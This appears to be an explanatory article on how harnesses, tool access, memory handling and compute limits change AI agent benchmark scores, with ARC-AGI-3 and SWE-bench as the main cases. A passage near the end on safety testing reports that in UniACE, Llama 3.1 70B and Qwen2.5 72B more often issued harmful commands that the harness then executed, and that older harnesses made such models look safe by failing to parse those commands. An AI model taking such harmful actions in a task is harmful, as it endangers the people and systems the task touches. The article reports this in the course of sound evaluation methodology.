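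Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game uses some or all of the same possible moves, which are five keys, an undo and a click on one cell. ARC Prize kept the list short so that the games would be hard because of their logic, not their controls. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts either text that names an available move or a structured reply with exactly one move. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness prompts the model again. The action space is therefore strictly fixed.

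ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize uses one hidden set for its competition and the other for the official leaderboard. It calls the leaderboard set "semi-private" because testing commercial models on it means sending the games to the companies that run those models.

### A score for efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on how few moves they need compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranked those who completed it by their number of moves and took a middle result as the human baseline, for example the third best of five. If the baseline is h moves and the agent needs a moves, its score for the level is

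S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The official harness stops an agent at five times the baseline, where completing the level would score only 4%.

Later levels count for more. The score for a game with n levels is

E = min(Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l, Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l·Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l),

where k is the number of levels completed and Sₗ is the score for level l. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first three gets at most 6/21, or 28.6%. The total score is the average over all games. A total of 25% could mean that the agent finished every game with twice the human number of moves, or that it played efficiently but got stuck early.

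ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts only moves in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries. An agent with Python could write a simulator of the game, try thousands of move sequences in it and then play only the best one. Only that sequence would affect its score, so a code tool could be very valuable.

### ARC Prize's rules on tools

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to test people and AI systems in the same way, so that neither has extra information or strategies. In ARC-AGI-3, the available moves are part of the task, and human testers make the same moves using buttons and keys. Code execution is off by default. If ARC Prize enables a tool, it must declare it in the model's public configuration file.

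Web search is off because ARC Prize worries that a model searching for help with a hidden game could reveal the game to the outside world. With Humanity's Last Exam, the worry was instead that a model would find leaked answers online.

ARC Prize can't fully enforce the ban on tools because, as it acknowledges in *ARC-AGI-3*, a model could be using its own tools behind its developer's API, where outsiders can't see them. "No tools" therefore means only that ARC Prize doesn't provide any.

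ARC Prize could also have made the comparison equal by giving every model Python. It argues against this because it wants the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system for playing these games. It considers even the choice of tools a way to add human insight. A designer who knows that Python suits grids with predictable rules would naturally enable it.

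Python arguably isn't special preparation for ARC-AGI-3, because coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code already come with it. ARC Prize lists systems with their own harnesses and tools on a separate community leaderboard, but it doesn't normally verify their scores.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

The official scores were close to zero at first. Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

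Five days later, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was responsible for much of Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost the record of its early moves.

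OpenAI built its own version of the harness, which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

| Harness | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | No result |

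Comparing the two public scores shows that the settings nearly tripled the result. The fivefold difference between 7.8% and 38.3% combines the effect of the settings with the difference between the two sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes the two when it compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%.

There is no simple way to correct for the different games. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games, but another model might not.

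OpenAI mainly argues that a benchmark should test models as people use them. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and ChatGPT and Codex run them this way. Testing a model in a harness without these features may therefore reveal little about how well it works in practice.

ARC Prize wants a neutral interface so that differences between scores come from the models, which is also why SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in one simple harness. But The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features already available for Claude, which would have made the interface less neutral than it appeared.

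OpenAI's case is also fairly strong by ARC Prize's own standard of treating people and AI alike. Human testers remember why they pressed a key, while a model that loses its reasoning after every move knows why it made a move only if it wrote the reason down. However, OpenAI tested only its own model, so its experiment can't show whether Sol would beat Opus 5 if each had its best settings.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general API settings that are available to everyone. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

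### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing memory. For Astra, these preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results on the semi-private games:

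| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
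| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points without adding a game move or a code tool, so a fixed action space alone doesn't make scores comparable.

The highest Adapter score, 99.9%, came from a run at high effort, but the Standard score of 62.7% came from a run at a different effort level. The Adapter score of 98.6% is the better comparison because it matches the Standard run's effort. The choice makes little difference here, because the two Adapter scores are only 1.3 points apart. ARC Prize normally runs each test only once, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

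The harness also changed how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, the score was close to 100% at every effort level, so more effort could hardly raise it.

Without reasoning effort, the Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. This is surprising if that setting switches off the model's private reasoning, because the Adapter would then have little reasoning to preserve. In that case, much of the gain may come from how it handles the rest of the conversation. Testing this would require separate runs, one with only compaction and one with only retained reasoning.

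With the Standard harness, the model has to rely on its notes for much of this work. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it had invented for the games. For example, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` recorded a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms. This resembles code, but no program ran it, so Astra still had to work out the consequences and make each move itself.

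Many reports, including launch coverage by the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

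Readers can make the same mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists ARC-AGI-3 scores from both harnesses in a single column. GPT-5.6's 7.78% is a Standard score, but GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter, because its best Standard score was much lower. By November 2026, the list also had 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. With scores this close to 100%, the benchmark can hardly separate the strongest models, whichever harness they use.

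### PRO-LONG and the effect of Python

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues at Duke University. PRO-LONG saves every move and the resulting board in a text file. The agent can search this file and run its own code in a sandbox, but it has the same game moves as any other player.

In this setup, Astra wrote new tools for each game, including programs that read the board, modelled the rules and searched for a good plan. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the guards that patrol the maze. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

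Fox and colleagues measured the effect of such tools by giving GPT-5.5 progressively more of them on the 25 public games. They allowed up to 500 moves per game and up to 20 per turn.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, with a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The same plus text search | 27.2% |
| The same plus Python | 38.3% |
| The same plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| All tools but no log | 24.0% |

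Adding Python raised the score by 11.1 points, the largest gain from any of the tools. The writing and editing tools added another 2.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Python was much less useful without the log. An agent with every tool but no log scored about the same as one that had the log but could only read it. The log could grow to 320,000 lines, far more than the model could read at once, and an agent with code could find and compare the relevant moves. How much one addition helps depends on the other, as with Python and web search on question-answering tests.

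Every agent in the experiment had the log, the tools or both, so the results can't show what Python would add to a bare model. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% can't serve as the missing baseline, because it comes from different games and from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and accepted only one move at a time.

The game m0r0 shows how code can save moves. The player controls two blocks in a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a model of the game and used it to search for routes, some more than 50 moves long. The moves it tried in this model didn't count as moves in the game. It scored 100% in all five attempts with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

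PRO-LONG wouldn't qualify as a neutral interface under ARC Prize's rules, because its instructions include hints from people who know the benchmark. One hint is that most games have a limited number of steps, and another is to look for connected areas of the same colour. The hints are short, and the agent without a log got them too.

### Other agents that write code

ARC Prize also allows code in its competition, where teams submit open-source systems. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, by Tufa Labs. The Duck uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python in a live session. The second- and third-place systems look at pictures of the board and choose moves from the list.

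This doesn't show that using Python was why the system won the prize, because the other two systems used a different model, Gemma-4-31B, and the three teams handled memory differently. Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better models and the use of images as well as text. It also found that ready-made tools lowered performance and that the model did better when it could improvise.

Code execution alone is not enough for a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to play the public games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% at a cost of $2,912, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. An earlier agent by the Duke team used Python to search its game logs and scored 50.2%. Another coding agent, baseline1, scored 99.0% by writing a model of each game and planning with it.

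All three could run code and played the same public games, but they used different prompts and memory methods. The results also date from different months, so newer models may account for part of the range of scores.

### Human testers without an interpreter

ARC Prize gives another reason for keeping PRO-LONG's results separate. A PRO-LONG score reflects the combined performance of the model and its tools, but ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter, so the score isn't a fair measure of how the model alone compares with a person.

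People who could test their plans in a program would probably waste fewer moves too, which would lower the human baseline and the agent's score. Suppose, for illustration, that people without Python need 40 moves for a level and an agent with Python also needs 40. The agent scores 100%. If people with the same tools needed only 25 moves, the agent would score (25/40)², or 39%.

An experimenter could solve this problem by giving the tools to both people and models, or to neither. ARC Prize's official tests give them to neither, but the conditions still aren't identical. A model in the Standard harness can keep written notes, while human testers had no scratchpad. The model also gets the board as text, whereas people see it as a picture.

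Some of these differences may make the comparison fairer. People can remember their earlier plans without writing them down, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move needs some substitute for that memory. The same argument supports using the Provider Adapter, since keeping the model's reasoning is more like human memory than like a new tool. The argument doesn't extend to Python, because people can't run a search program in their heads.

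### The Duke harness on two games

ARC Prize's suspicion of specialised harnesses began with a test before the benchmark's launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen.

The Duke team's harness let the model use Python to search its history. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with the harness and 0.0% without one. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that success on games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

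These two games illustrate that conclusion poorly, because neither was among the three the researchers had worked with. By ARC Prize's own description, the harness succeeded on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. A harness can therefore help enormously on one game and not at all on the next, so a high score on a few games is weak evidence of performance on the rest.

The same team's later results suggest that code and memory can help more widely. In PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% over all 25 public games. But the games were already public by then, so the team could have adapted its harness to them, even unintentionally. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves, which shows how misleading public scores can be.

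Hidden games are a better test. When ARC Prize selects a community submission for verification, it runs the system on the semi-private set and accepts the result if the score is within 15 points of the public score. A system that had only memorised the public games would fail this check.

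## Which scores can be compared, and what each tool condition can show

A benchmark score depends on at least five things: the model, the harness, the tool condition, the budget (steps, tokens, time and computing power) and the set of tasks. It also depends on chance, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. As a formula,

score = S(model, harness, tool condition, budget, tasks) + chance.

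Comparing two scores shows the effect of one factor only if the other four are the same. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's scores in ARC Prize's two official harnesses shows the effect of the harness, because the model, reasoning effort, moves and games were the same.

Even if four factors match, the result may hold only for the values the experimenter chose. A tool that raises one model's score may lower another's.

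### Two models under two tool conditions

Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools with Bash alone on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found that which of two models did better depended on the tools.

| Model | Full tools | Bash only | Effect of the full tools, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | +23.2 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | −3.6 |
| Mistral's lead, points | +2.8 | −24.0 | |

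The interaction effect is the difference between the two leads:

I = 2.8 − (−24.0) = 26.8 points.

The difference between the two tool effects is the same number, 23.2 − (−3.6) = 26.8. If the interaction were zero, Mistral would have the same lead under both conditions, and either condition could be used to compare the models.

Experiments with more models and harnesses need a more general definition. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, splits each score into parts:

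score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all scores, α is the model's average minus μ, and β is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ is the average score of the model-harness pair minus (μ + α + β), and ε is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

The same formula works for tool conditions. In the table above, μ is 62.3%, α for Mistral is −5.3 points and β for the full tools is +4.9 points, which add up to a predicted score of 61.9% for Mistral with full tools. It scored 68.6%, so γ is 6.7 points. This is a quarter of the 26.8-point difference between the two models' tool effects, because the interaction is spread over four cells. The interaction accounts for 46% of the variation among the four scores, measured by squared deviations, the model for 29% and the tool condition for 25%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so these shares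 include some chance variation.

On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mistral trailed Nemotron by 7.9 points with full tools and by 6.7 points with Bash only. The gap was about 1 point wider with full tools, so the choice of tools made almost no difference to this comparison.

A harness can also change two models' scores by a large amount without changing the gap between them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in each harness. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the gap between it and each of the other two did depend on the harness.

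### How much could be chance

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically fall from the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind. For a success rate p on n tasks, with one attempt each, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for success rates near 50%, treating all runs as independent.

| Quantity | 500 tasks | 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
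| One score | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Difference between two scores | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Interaction from four scores | 4.5 | 10.6 |

Chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors. Mistral's 2.8-point lead with full tools is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 26.8-point interaction is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On Terminal-Bench, two standard errors is about 21 points, so the true interaction could be anywhere from −22 to +20, and the small measured interaction is only weak evidence that the tools don't matter there.

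These standard errors are usually too large for agents that attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both agents and others are too hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out when the experimenter compares results task by task. Suppose one agent alone solved b tasks and the other alone solved c. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

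Pairing matters for Nemotron 550B, which solved 18 more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks with Bash alone than with the full tools. Under the unpaired formula, this gain is little more than one standard error and looks like chance, but it was significant in Fan and colleagues' paired test. A significant result means the two conditions had different outcomes on at most about 75 tasks. For instance, if Nemotron solved 46 tasks only with Bash and 28 only with the full tools, the standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 3.0.

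Pairing results by task doesn't make up for a very small sample. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in one harness and 40.0% in another, a difference of only four tasks. Even if the results differed on no other task, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same harness did worst with all three models, which is stronger evidence of a difference between harnesses.

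### General and specialised harnesses

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks, so most published scores were hard to compare.

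On some benchmarks, the researchers ran the models in both a general harness and one designed for the benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time. These percentages are rough because the comparisons share tasks and some models appear at two levels of reasoning effort.

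The general harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, so a buyer on a budget might still prefer it. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with browser-use, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, an agent that works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models.

A specialised harness can also contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of τ-bench's official harnesses included examples from the benchmark in its prompts. They learned this only by analysing the logs after paying for the runs, and they excluded the harness from their results.

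### Seven benchmarks in one harness

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into a single harness, keeping each benchmark's tasks and success criteria. It tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs and compared some of the results with scores from the benchmarks' original software.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | UniACE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% | +26.6 |
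| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% | +35.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% | −32.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% | −35.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain on the database tasks seems to come mainly from the action mapping. The original harness often failed to parse actions from plain text, whereas UniACE uses structured tool calls.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o led the other model by 41.2 points in the original harness but trailed it by 27.0 in UniACE, a change of 68.2 points. Based on a sample of the logs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. The reversal probably reflects how well GPT-4o fits the new harness more than which model is better at customer service. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o led in both harnesses. The original scores come from earlier runs, so conditions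 other than the harness may also have changed.

Scores from live websites aren't comparable with scores from saved pages, even with the same model and questions. In UniACE's harness, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on a set of web-search tasks with live access and 59.0% with saved copies of the reference pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, and others filled the prompt with advertisements. The saved copies also made the evidence easier to find, so the 34.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of unreliable websites alone.

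### Does the model or the harness matter more?

In the essay *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues predicted scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, pairs of models kept the same order across two harnesses only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

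The essay calls its analysis a first pass. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which is a serious weakness in the data because it makes the effects of the harnesses hard to separate from those of the benchmarks. Controlling for cost may also hide some of the differences between models, since the price of a run depends partly on the model.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for coding agents. The table shows how much of the variation in agents' ability he attributed to each source.

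| Data | Model | Harness | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. If a model has run in only one harness, and that harness has run no other model, nobody can separate their effects on the score. The second row uses only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. This leaves ten models and ten harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

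The two analyses may conflict less than they appear to, because such shares depend on which models and harnesses are in the data. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. Models are bound to differ greatly over such a long period. The leading models of a single month would differ much less, and the harness could easily decide their ranking. Interactions between model and harness can also be large for one pair of models but small on average. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score in the overlapping data, 53%, with an agent made by the software company EPAM, while GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%, with the same agent.

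### Why more tasks may not help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether a ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation with similar tasks or harnesses. They analysed 22 benchmarks. For a benchmark with T tasks and H harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × harness)/H + V(rest)/(T·H)].

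V is variance. V(model) measures lasting differences between models, and the other terms in the denominator measure what can disturb the ranking. R is 1 if nothing disturbs it and close to 0 if the ranking is mostly noise.

As the number of tasks grows, the second and fourth terms of the denominator shrink towards zero, but V(model × harness)/H stays the same because only adding harnesses can reduce it. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the harnesses available, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise R by at most about 0.10.

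Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose an agent even when it is a poor guide to which model is best.

### When the harness made little difference

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that models did no better in two popular coding products than in its own simpler harnesses. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics had suspected that METR underestimated models by not testing them in the harnesses their developers had optimised for them.

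METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the role of chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness Triframe in 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

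This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, because a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for people who check in on the agent's work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses and found that Claude models were much more sensitive to the harness. Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions differed by up to 28 points between harnesses, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Opus also depended on the harness more than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend on it less.

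The 28-point gap leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. The tools differed less in METR's comparison, because Codex works much like ReAct but with a better editing tool. The two comparisons also used different tasks, so both results can be right.

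### Memory limits as part of the test

An agent that can only click needs little memory on the test machine, but one with Bash can install large programs, so the machine's limits partly determine what it can do.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power, and the system stopped any task that exceeded its allowance. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest setting.

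Raising the limits to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Raising them further cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

In one task, the agent must fit a statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis, which can use up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed within the memory limit. Tight limits therefore favour models that happen to use little memory, and a ranking could change with the size of the machine.

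The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the setup.

### One common framework

These results can support the case for comparing models in a single standard harness. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with the same first author as *UniACE*, argues that evaluators should fix everything around the model, so that only the model can cause a difference in scores.

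The proposed framework would standardise how the harness builds prompts, manages memory and reads tool calls. Small differences in these can decide whether an agent completes a task. For example, a strict parser rejects a tool call with a stray comma, while a lenient one repairs it. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and environment, so one could still offer only clicks and another a shell. The framework would have version numbers, and evaluators wouldn't directly compare scores from different versions.

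Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow rather than on different aircraft, even though no real flight is so uniform. Developers of products such as Claude Code could still improve their harnesses, because product tests and model tests measure different things.

The proposal's main weakness is that one harness doesn't suit every model equally well. The position paper rejects Claude Code as a common harness because a competitor's model would have to work with software designed for Claude. A neutral harness can also unintentionally suit some models better than others. GPT-4o fell behind GPT-3.5 Turbo in *UniACE*, and in Starace's experiment a harness with separate planning and reviewing roles beat ReAct on the harder questions for Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5.

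Evaluators could run every model in two or three fixed harnesses and report all the scores, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel at several speeds and angles because the better shape at one speed may be worse at another. If the ranking stays the same across harnesses, it probably reflects the models; otherwise, which model is better depends on the harness. Using several harnesses requires more runs per task, but Hardy and colleagues' formula suggests that using fewer tasks and more harnesses would often be worthwhile.

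### Matching the conditions to the question

| Question | Suitable conditions | What the result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Same harness, tools, budget and tasks for every model, preferably in several harnesses | Which model does better under these conditions | Which would win with other tools, or the best each can do |
| Which harness is better? | Same models, tools, budget and tasks in every harness | How much the harness helps these models | Which part of the harness helps, or whether it would help other models |
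| Can the agent use a particular interface? | Only that interface, with terminals, APIs and other routes blocked | How well the agent clicks, types or calls functions | Whether it could do the job better another way |
| How well will a product work? | The product's own harness, tools, permissions and limits, on tasks like those of its users | How the whole product performs | How much of the result is due to the model |
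| What is the most a model can do? | Open tools, a large budget and several harnesses adapted to the model | That the model can do at least this much | That it can't do more |

Comparing models and assessing safety call for nearly opposite designs. To compare models, an evaluator gives them all the same tools, even if some would do better with others. To assess safety, the evaluator has to look for the tools and harness with which a model performs best, because someone who wants to misuse it will do the same. A low score with only clicks allowed, or in a harness that the model uses poorly, is no evidence that the model is safe. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running the model in several harnesses and taking the best result.

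However, the best of several scores tends to be too high, because luck helps determine which score is highest. Suppose five harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5.3 points, as it might with 89 tasks. The highest of the five would be about 6 points above the true success rate on average. An evaluator can correct for this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

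Tests of an agent's willingness to do harm have a related problem. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety benchmark into *UniACE*, the share of safe interactions fell by 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B, to 21.0%, and by 14.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B, to 22.9%. They suggest that the new harness carried out more of the models' actions. In the old harness, a model could seem safe because the software failed to parse its harmful command.

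To predict how a product will perform, an evaluator should test the product as it is, including its flaws. A company that lets its agent use a browser but not a shell learns little from a score obtained with Bash enabled. The evaluator also has to repeat the test after major updates, since a new model may respond differently to the same tools.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge whether two scores are comparable only if both reports describe the test conditions. The table checks one published result, Mistral-Medium-3.5's 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Bash only, against a short list of these conditions.

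| What to disclose | Fan and colleagues' result |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Mistral-Medium-3.5 with 128 billion parameters, run on the researchers' own servers at temperature 0 |
| Harness | Their own, with planning switched on; it shortens or summarises old material when the conversation gets long |
| Tools enabled | Bash, a tool for updating the plan and one for recalling earlier output |
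| Tools used | No recall calls; 32.8% of runs ended before the agent had edited a file |
| Budget | 300 steps, a context window of 128,000 tokens and up to 16,384 output tokens per turn |
| Access and machine limits | Bash runs in a separate container for each task; no web search tool, because a search could reveal the published fix |
| Tasks and grading | All 500 tasks; the project's hidden tests must pass |
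| Attempts and uncertainty | One attempt per task; standard error of 2.2 points; paired test against the full tools |
| Cost | $1.72 per task at August 2026 prices |

The row on access and machine limits is the easiest to leave incomplete. A report should state whether Bash can connect to the internet, what the container's memory and processor limits are, and what happens when the agent exceeds them.
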